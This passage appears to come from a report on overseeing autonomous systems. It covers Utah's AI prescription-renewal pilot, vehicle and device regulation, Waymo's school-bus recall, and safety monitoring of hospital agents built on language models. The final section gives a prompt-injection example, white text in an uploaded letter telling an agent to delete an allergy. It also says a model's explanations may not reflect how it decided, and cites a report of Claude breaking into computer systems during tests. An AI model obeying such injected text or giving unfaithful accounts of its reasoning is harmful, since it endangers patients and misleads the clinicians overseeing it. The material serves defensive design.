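On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned about it only after it went live. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. Officials invited the board to examine the data and complained that its members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

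The state's reply is a good argument against suspending phase one, but it doesn't address the board's concern about what happens when doctors stop checking first. The complaint about consultation also looks fair. The plan attached to the agreement included a promise to share results with the medical board, so it is odd that nobody told the board the pilot existed.

The two sides also differ over how much patient information the system needs. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not a recent kidney test or a new diagnosis. The Office admits in its memo that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It still recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their full health record or have a free video appointment. It reasoned that perhaps a tenth to a quarter of US adults have no regular primary care provider, and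 that doctors and pharmacists also often renew prescriptions on limited information. This argument is reasonable for the low-risk drugs on the list but weaker for blood thinners, for which the Office proposed regular physician visits and up-to-date blood tests.

The memo also found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The Office proposed deleting the clause and now prohibits companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

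In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, and the state had started an independent review of the results. The original 12 months ran out in October 2026, and the pilot could not continue beyond that without a decision by the state. That month, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) described Doctronic's pilot and three others, and reported that two large health systems had joined the experiment.

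### UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use *type approval*, in which an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the US and Canada, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

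UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describe similar duties for manufacturers:

- Run a *safety management system*, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the driving system, and have it audited.
- Write a safety case showing that the vehicle can do all of the driving without unreasonable risk.
- Test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and show that the test tools are credible.
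- Monitor vehicles in service and report on their performance.
- Fit a recorder that stores safety-relevant data.

The vehicle has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. That makes sense because a manufacturer can tune a car to pass a known track test. But an official then has to judge an argument, and two officials may judge the same one differently.

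Countries that apply a UN Regulation generally accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer might take a weak safety case to the least demanding authority. In January, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to authorities receiving another country's approval. The British representative replied that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval. The UN group is writing guidance on interpreting the rules, which should reduce differences between authorities.

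Countries normally have six months to object to a new UN Regulation, so No. 185 should take effect around January 2027. A Global Technical Regulation joins a UN register once countries adopt it, but it doesn't bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law, a process that countries voting for it have to begin. The US planned to publish the draft global regulation for public comment, and China was preparing a more detailed national regulation based on it. UN News expected both sets of rules to enter into force in about one month, which doesn't match the usual procedure for either.

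### Self-certification in the US, authorisation in Britain

A US manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets the federal safety standards and needs no approval before selling it. The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate afterwards and order a recall. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and most were written on the assumption that a person would be driving. A car can therefore meet them even if nobody outside the company has examined how well its software drives.

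Vehicles without manual controls strain this system. In September 2026, US regulators opened an inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Under type approval, an authority would have had to examine the vehicle before Tesla could sell it. Checks made after a manufacturer certifies its own vehicle can be slow. In 2023, NHTSA began investigating whether Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had properly certified its vehicle without manual controls. It closed the investigation in August 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles on public roads.

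Self-certification lets companies improve their vehicles quickly, and the threat of a recall gives them a reason to be careful. It works best when defects show up early and in large numbers, so it is less suitable for a rare failure to detect a pedestrian, which might not appear until a fleet has driven millions of miles.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must be satisfied that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it. The Act's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A service with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator.

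The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it misleading information, and senior managers can be personally liable. These offences target omissions such as Cruise's failure to report that its taxi had dragged a woman. In 2025 the government said it expected to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots before then.

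### Machinery in the EU

EU Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the regulation as passed in 2023 requires an independent organisation, called a *notified body*, to assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A network that stops a robot arm when it detects a person, and keeps learning in the factory, would clearly need this assessment.

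The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether the term covers a network that the manufacturer freezes after training. A frozen network could miss a crouching worker as easily as one that keeps learning, so it would be strange to exempt it on the grounds that its mistakes stay the same. A cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body before designing the product around an exemption.

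A vision system that protects workers could also have counted as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which would have meant meeting two sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that under Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

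Manufacturers will probably have less duplicate paperwork, but the AI requirements could arrive about 18 months after the new machinery rules start to apply. The general safety requirements apply throughout, and manufacturers can use suitable standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the machinery regulation, so a notified body will have to rely more on its own judgement.

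### The FDA's routes for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration has three main routes to market, and the right one depends on the device's risk and on whether something similar already exists:

- **510(k) clearance:** The developer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one legally on sale. This is the usual route for moderate-risk devices. It is relatively quick, but a series of small differences can add up to a device quite unlike the original.
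- **De Novo classification:** This is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA sets conditions that later devices of the same kind must also meet. IDx-DR, the system that screens for diabetic eye disease, took this route in 2018.
- **Premarket approval:** The developer of a high-risk device has to provide scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that it is reasonably safe and effective. The first insulin pump to adjust its own background dose in the US took this route in 2016.

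Under any of these routes, the FDA can also agree in advance to a plan for specified later changes.

Some software for clinicians falls outside device regulation if they can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. An agent that renews prescriptions before any clinician reviews them would be unlikely to qualify. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. For now, Utah's small AI office is therefore doing much of the work that the FDA would normally do for a device.

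### What each regime asks for

| Regime | What the developer has to show | Who checks | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah pilot | Acceptable results at each phase | The state, the company's physicians and an independent reviewer | The company's application and records of individual cases |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A sound safety case and management system | A national approval authority | Most of the safety case |
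| US vehicles | Compliance with federal equipment standards | The manufacturer, then NHTSA if it investigates | Test evidence, unless NHTSA obtains and publishes it |
| Britain's Act | Safe and legal self-driving | The government | Probably most of the safety case |
| EU machinery | Compliance with the essential safety requirements | The manufacturer, or a notified body for some functions | The technical file, which authorities can request |
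| FDA | Equivalence to an existing device, or reasonable safety and effectiveness | The FDA | Source code, most training data and much of the full application |

Utah's arrangement is the least demanding in some respects, but it is unusually open. The state has published the agreement, the drug list and summaries of the results, so a critic can see that the agreement has no pass marks and ask for some. Robotaxi passengers can't do the same. Companies have good reasons to keep their source code and maps private, but those reasons hardly apply to the criteria for expanding a service or pulling it back. Regulators could require companies to publish those criteria before each stage begins.

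## Monitoring in service and controlling changes

Most of the evidence about an agent comes after its approval. A driverless shuttle will encounter more situations in its first year of full service than in all its test stages, and its developer will probably change its software many times that year. The operator has to keep checking whether the claims in the safety case are still true and whether each update has broken something that used to work.

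### From a claim to an indicator

A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement taken in service that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The term comes from UL 4600. Each indicator belongs to a particular claim and has a threshold, and crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim is false (Herd and Heinemann, 2026, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*).

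To derive an indicator, the team asks what it would observe if the claim were wrong. It picks something that the machine's logs or the people nearby can record, sets a threshold, and decides in advance what to do if the measurement crosses it. Indicators for three agents might be:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital robot stops before it hits anyone | Stops that end within 0.3 metres of a person | Six in a month | Lower the top speed and inspect the brakes |
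| The prescription agent renews only drugs that are still suitable | Renewals that a pharmacist refuses as unsafe | Two in a month for any one drug | A doctor approves each renewal of that drug |
| The taxi stays stopped for a school bus with its signals on | Departures before the signals end | One | Investigate that day, and keep taxis away from bus routes until engineers know the cause |

Crashes and injuries are *lagging* indicators because they register only after harm has happened. *Leading* indicators, such as close stops or low-confidence detections, give earlier warning but may be only weakly related to harm.

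A threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose the hospital robot normally makes two close stops a month. A threshold of six would then produce a false alarm about once in 60 months. But if worn brakes doubled the true rate to four, the count would reach six in only 21% of months, so the problem would have about an even chance of going undetected for three months. A lower threshold would detect it sooner but cause more false alarms.

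### Keeping the safety case up to date

In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the *dynamic safety case*, which the operator keeps revising from field data. In the simplest version, when the data cross a threshold, engineers must reopen the relevant safety claim and then repair the system, narrow its operating limits or withdraw the claim.

Herd and Heinemann quantify this process for a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In design tests, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. In a simulator, their monitor counts a frame as a violation if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones, and it scores frames in groups of ten. With *r* good frames and *s* violations, belief that the indicator holds is *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2) and disbelief is *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2). The rest is uncertainty, which Herd, Kelly and Trapp calculated in the same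 way for their object detector.

Seven good frames and three violations give a belief of 0.58, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Adding these ten results to the 2,440 from the design tests would only lower the detection rate from 95.66% to 95.55%. Herd and Heinemann therefore use a rule that reduces confidence in the claim immediately after a violation and restores it slowly with good frames.

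That is sensible for an alarm, but the resulting number is no longer an estimate of how often the network fails. The monitor also relies on the simulator for the position of every cone. On a real road, nobody has a list of the cones the car missed, so an operator would need a substitute, such as cones that the lidar detected but the camera did not, or a sample of recordings checked by people.

Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, so that the operator doesn't keep switching a function on and off. This approach suits cone detection, where a few bad frames may be harmless, much better than it suits driving near school buses.

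### Incident reports

An operator's indicators are usually private, so regulators also require reports. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. These reports can lead to investigations quickly. A Waymo taxi hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, and the company's crash report led to an investigation five days later (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

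The order covers only crashes, however, so it does not require companies to report a taxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The first federal investigation of that behaviour began with a news story. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a taxi in Atlanta stopped for a bus on 22 September 2025, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October. It thought other incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. A rule requiring companies to report serious traffic violations near children would have given NHTSA a count of these incidents.

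### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the largest body of field evidence on driverless vehicles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports, sorted them into 11 types, and compared the rates with those of human drivers in the same places. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types showed a significant increase.

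Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian involved | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| An injury, with one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

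The counts in the first three rows were calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences. With only three serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. The count could also rise, because Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious and lists the crash as "unknown" until it has the report.

### How the human benchmark works

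Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police records, dividing the number of passenger vehicles in crashes by the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the researchers divide the reported injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

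The researchers also adjust for where the taxis drive. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair comparison is with the 4.8 that people would average on the same mix of roads. A fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would have a slightly higher rate than the unadjusted human average of 2.8, but a rate 38% lower than the adjusted average of 4.8.

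An outsider can easily compare crash rates that use different units. US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi fleet's rate counts its own vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make the fleet look about 1.8 times worse than it is.

### The insurers' analysis

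The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It removed duplicates from the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. It then excluded incidents that were not on a public road, were not actually crashes or happened under manual driving, which left 736 from several companies.

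Many of these incidents were trivial, so the three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They decided that 22% qualified. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 of these occurred during Waymo's driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's rate ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

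The judgement about reporting is subjective, but only a large error would reverse the result. The researchers would have had to count 203 crashes instead of 64 for Waymo's rate to match the human rate.

According to Claims Journal (2026), Waymo responded that the IIHS data validates its own analysis at 56.7 million miles, which had found 79% fewer injury crashes, compared with 81% fewer in the IIHS study. The agreement shows that Waymo's adjustment for under-reporting did not create the reduction. But the two studies cover nearly the same driving and use crash reports and mileage from the same company, so they are not independent evidence.

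### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's taxis may drive in easier conditions than human drivers do. TechSpot notes that half of the taxis' crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Adjusting for location partly corrects for this, since it compares driving in the same parts of a city. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage is an annual average. It also can't account for differences between nearby roads, such as when a taxi takes back streets and a commuter takes the main road a block away.

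The taxis in that study were empty for nearly half of their miles, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo has a good answer to this, which is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which they deployed fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

The reliance on company data is harder to remove. Companies must report crashes, and NHTSA can act against any that don't, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily. Most other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Still, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to account for the whole difference in injury crashes, which is very unlikely.

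Critics also object to a benchmark that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says a rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a partial substitute, it cites insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving, in which its taxis had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent models and 92% fewer than all drivers. The comparison with recent models still includes drunk drivers, however.

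Finally, the total combines many versions of the software. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that most of the miles are recent. Almost four fifths of the miles to June 2026 came after January 2025, and the reduction in injury crashes hardly changed. That is reassuring about the average, but a release could make one dangerous behaviour much more common without visibly changing the average.

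### What the mileage can say about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. A rough calculation supports this. At the US rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles. The table gives the 95% upper limit on Waymo's death rate for different numbers of deaths:

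| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even a perfect record would not quite show that the taxis beat the national rate. That rate is also the wrong benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads.

The fall in serious injuries suggests that deaths have fallen too, if a serious crash is no more likely to be fatal when a Waymo taxi is involved. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but they can't reveal new kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

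### A software release and the school buses

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of its school-bus problem. Waymo's software had long included a feature that moves the taxi out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. After that, a taxi waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. Neither the feature nor the new prediction method was dangerous alone, and testing the new method by itself could easily have missed the problem they caused together.

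| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet gets the August release |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first event it later links to the defect |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix early |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches the fleet in stages |
| 20 November | The Austin school district asks Waymo to stop driving at school bus times |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
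| 12 January 2026 | A taxi passes a bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer |
| 25 March | Another taxi passes a bus in Austin, according to Talk1370 |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Koopman asked whether Waymo's own monitoring had missed the behaviour or whether the company had failed to act on it. By Waymo's account, its monitoring recorded an event within days of the wide release, but the company took more than five weeks to decide on a fix. An indicator triggered by a single event could have led Waymo to restrict the taxis near buses in September.

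Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) counts 19 violations by Waymo's taxis since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring the district about its software updates. These five show that the reassurance came too early, but they don't prove that the fix failed, because the last violation was on 14 November, before the fix had reached every taxi.

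The later violations are better evidence. School Transportation News reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January. That is five more in about nine weeks, including some holidays, which is a lower rate than before, as one would expect if the fix had removed one cause and left others. In its recall, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, fewer than the violations in Austin alone.

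NHTSA's query into Waymo's school bus incidents covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said its software fix was complete. Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations, in addition to those in Austin. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept the total confidential and has not yet concluded that the fix failed. It also quotes Waymo as saying that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

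### What should come before the word "fixed"

The recall report refers to "successful validation" of the fix but gives no results. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November and filed the recall just over three weeks later. Even three school weeks without a violation would have shown, at 95% confidence, only that Austin's rate was below one a week. Showing a tenfold improvement on 1.5 a week would take 20 clean school weeks. Waymo therefore needed other evidence before it could claim that the problem was over:

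- A cause for every known violation, including those that didn't match the defect in the recall.
- Reruns of recorded encounters with the new software, to see whether the taxi would still decide to set off. Waymo's taxis must have met thousands of stopped buses.
- Staged tests with the district's own buses, from every direction of approach. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo collected data on Austin's buses in December, after the fix was already in every taxi.
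- Tests of the complete service, including what a remote assistant sees and answers.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of times each taxi had encountered a stopped school bus, the software version in each incident, and the measures and criteria used in every relevant test. The number of encounters is needed to tell whether a drop in violations is due to better software or to fewer encounters with stopped school buses.

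Waymo should also have restricted the service until it had the evidence. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient. The company was more cautious a year later. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because taxis had entered closed freeway lanes and, separately, had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that the taxis are staying off freeways for now. Narrowing the operating limits before repairing the software is the right order.

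### A good average and a repeated failure

Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it also said its taxis had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Taxis can have a low injury rate and still pass school buses illegally. Suppose they illegally passed 50 school buses, and each pass had a 1 in 500 chance of injuring a child. The expected harm is 0.1 injuries, which is negligible next to the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's taxis avoided, according to its comparison. If no child is hurt, the violations don't appear in the crash statistics at all.

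Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video. But videos provided the data on whether the taxis stop for school buses.

The Texas Tribune quotes a school official as saying that human drivers who get a ticket tend not to reoffend. After Waymo gets a ticket, its taxis keep driving the same way until engineers change the software, but a correct fix then reaches every taxi.

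### Agreeing changes in advance

The FDA's term for a plan of later changes that it agrees to in advance is *predetermined change control plan*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes its three parts, which the agency reviews together with the device. Suppose the developer of an eye-screening system like IDx-DR wants it to work with new cameras:

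- **Planned changes:** Support up to three more camera models by retraining the part of the software that corrects colour and contrast.
- **Methods:** Test each camera on 1,000 patients with the disease and 1,000 without it, none of them in the training data. Find at least 87% of the disease, correctly clear at least 90% of the other patients, and report results by age and ethnicity. Start with two clinics and keep the old version ready.
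- **Impact assessment:** A new camera might hide damage at the edge of the image. Specialists will compare the edges in a sample of images before release.

Under the plan, the developer can release the update without another submission only if the new camera passes testing. The plan doesn't cover changes it doesn't describe, such as detecting glaucoma as well.

The size of the test matters as much as the pass mark. If the software finds 87 of 100 diseased cases, its true detection rate could be from about 79% to 92%. If it finds 870 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 85% to 89%.

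A plan like this would have helped with the school buses only if somebody had realised that changing how the software predicts traffic could affect whether the vehicle stops for a bus. For software with so many connected parts, it is safer to rerun every safety scenario after each update, and to add each new failure to the set permanently.

### Drift

An agent can also get worse even if nobody changes it. *Drift* is a change in the inputs, or in what they imply, that makes a model less accurate than it was at release. For example, drift can occur when roadworks start using a new style of cone or a hospital buys a new blood analyser.

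In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) built seven models from US veterans' hospital admissions in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed this change, while a rule such as "alert the doctor when predicted risk is above 20%" would have produced more and more unnecessary alerts.

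Drift can also be sudden. Wong and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model at 24 US hospitals around the arrival of Covid-19. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but daily alerts rose by 43%. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since the remaining patients were sicker. Even so, staff received more than twice as many alerts per patient. The share of patients who set off an alert is a good leading indicator, because a hospital can calculate it the same day, without waiting to learn who had sepsis.

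Measuring accuracy is harder once doctors act on the model's advice. Suppose 100 patients set off an alert and 40 of them would develop sepsis without treatment. If early antibiotics prevent 15 of those cases, the records will show 25 correct alerts instead of 40, and the model will appear to have drifted because its alerts led to effective treatment. Retraining it on those records would teach it that patients like those 15 are safe. The hospital should record which patients got treatment because of an alert and have doctors review a sample of those cases before retraining the model.

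## Agents built on language models

A sepsis model produces a risk score, which a hospital can monitor for drift. A *large language model*, by contrast, can write almost any text, because it learned from a huge collection of documents to continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to *tools*, which are functions that other software runs, such as searching a patient's record or placing an order. The model writes a request to use a tool, an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next request. This repeats until the model writes that the task is complete.

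The program that carries out the requests is conventional software. Engineers can read and test it in the usual way, so it is the best place for most safety limits.

### What the model adds to the problem

Agents built on language models have a very wide range of possible actions. An agent that uses one of 12 tools at each of ten steps has about 62 billion possible sequences of tools, before counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

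A language model can give different answers to the same input. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partners, explains that engineers usually build some randomness into these models. Testers therefore need to run each case more than once. If an agent mishandles a case 5% of the time, they have to run it 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake.

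A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction that was only part of the data. Deliberately exploiting this is called *prompt injection*. For example, a patient could upload a letter that says, in white text on a white page, that the penicillin allergy was a mistake and should be removed from the record. The model can also make this error without an attacker, for instance by acting on "increase warfarin to 5 mg" in a two-year-old letter that was addressed to somebody else.

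Most hospitals would rent the model from a supplier, who might replace it overnight while the hospital's own software stayed the same. The hospital also cannot rely on an agent to explain why it chose a dose. The model will generate a plausible explanation, but that text may not describe what produced the dose. If the explanation cites a kidney test, it is useful for a pharmacist to check the test, but doing so doesn't prove that the test affected the decision.

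### A medication agent on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to review inpatients' drug charts each morning, suggest changes and place routine orders. This is a wider job than in the Utah pilot, where the system can't change a dose. The operating limits for a shuttle mostly describe its surroundings. Here they also have to list what the agent may do:

| Permission | Actions | How the software enforces it |
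|---|---|---|
| Read | Records and drug charts of patients on this ward | The agent's account can't open any others |
| Propose | New drugs and changes of dose | The agent can write only to a list of drafts, and a doctor enters the order |
| Act with approval | Continuing an unchanged drug, booking a blood test | The order system holds each request until a named clinician approves it |
| Never | Ordering opioids, deleting allergies, changing its own permissions or logs | The agent has no tool for these actions |

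A hospital can prevent an agent from ordering opioids, whatever the model writes, by not giving it a tool for ordering them. Writing "never order opioids" in the model's instructions is less reliable because the model might not always comply. If it failed to follow the instruction once in 1,000 relevant decisions and made 3,000 such decisions a month, it would order opioids about three times a month.

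Permissions fail when someone sets them up incorrectly, so a technician should test them by logging in as the agent and attempting every forbidden action. Each approval must also apply to one exact order. If a doctor approves 5 mg, the order system should send the approved record directly, so that the agent cannot retype the dose as 50 mg.

STPA's questions about control actions work well for tools. They would probably turn up hazards like these:

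- The network is slow, the agent gets no confirmation and it orders the same dose again. Giving each order a unique number lets the pharmacy system discard the repeat.
- Two patients share a surname, and the agent opens the wrong record. The search tool should require a hospital number and a date of birth.
- The agent cancels one blood thinner in order to replace it, and the replacement waits overnight for approval. The system should make both changes together or neither.

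The last case also affects the fallback state, because stopping the agent halfway through a task can leave a patient without a drug. The system therefore has to keep existing orders active and send a pharmacist a list of the steps already taken.

Hard rules outside the model can catch some errors in medication orders. Suppose an adult already takes 1 gram of paracetamol four times a day, and the agent proposes adding two co-codamol tablets four times a day, each containing 500 mg of paracetamol. Either product alone stays within the usual daily limit of 4 grams of paracetamol, but together they provide 8 grams. A short program can add up the paracetamol in every product and reject the order. It should calculate the total from the patient's chart instead of using a total supplied by the agent.

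### Logs, versions and re-testing

An agent's log should record the model's exact version, the text the model received, every tool request and result, and who approved what. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's.

Such logs are hard to search afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its model, Claude, had broken into real computer systems during tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no others as serious. A hospital would do better to log each order in fixed fields from the start, so that a simple query can list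 every dose the agent changed.

The hospital should also *pin* the model, which means contracting for one exact version that the supplier can't change without notice. Error rates for one model are weak evidence about another. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), reviewers found reasoning errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations, but the rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst. They judged none of the errors critical. The reviewers assessed only the models' written reasoning, so they could have missed errors that didn't appear in it.

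The agent needs to be tested again after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, the hospital needs about 3,000 test cases without a serious error. Running them would cost $120 at the 4 cents per patient that a language model cost in a recent Kenyan trial, but checking the answers would take 250 hours if a pharmacist needed five minutes for each. The tests and pass marks could be agreed in advance in a change control plan.

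Software can enforce this step by blocking any update that fails its tests or lacks the required records. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of such mechanisms and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic use.

### What clinical studies have found

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. It is only indirect evidence about agents, because the model advised clinicians rather than acting on its own.

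Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the result was compatible with odds from 45% lower to 8% higher. The officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans did improve.

The assistant raised a red alert when it judged that something in the notes was wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts:

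| Experts' view of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Since most of the advice was safe, the officers' most common mistake was probably to ignore part of it. A doctor approving the medication agent's orders could likewise reject good ones.

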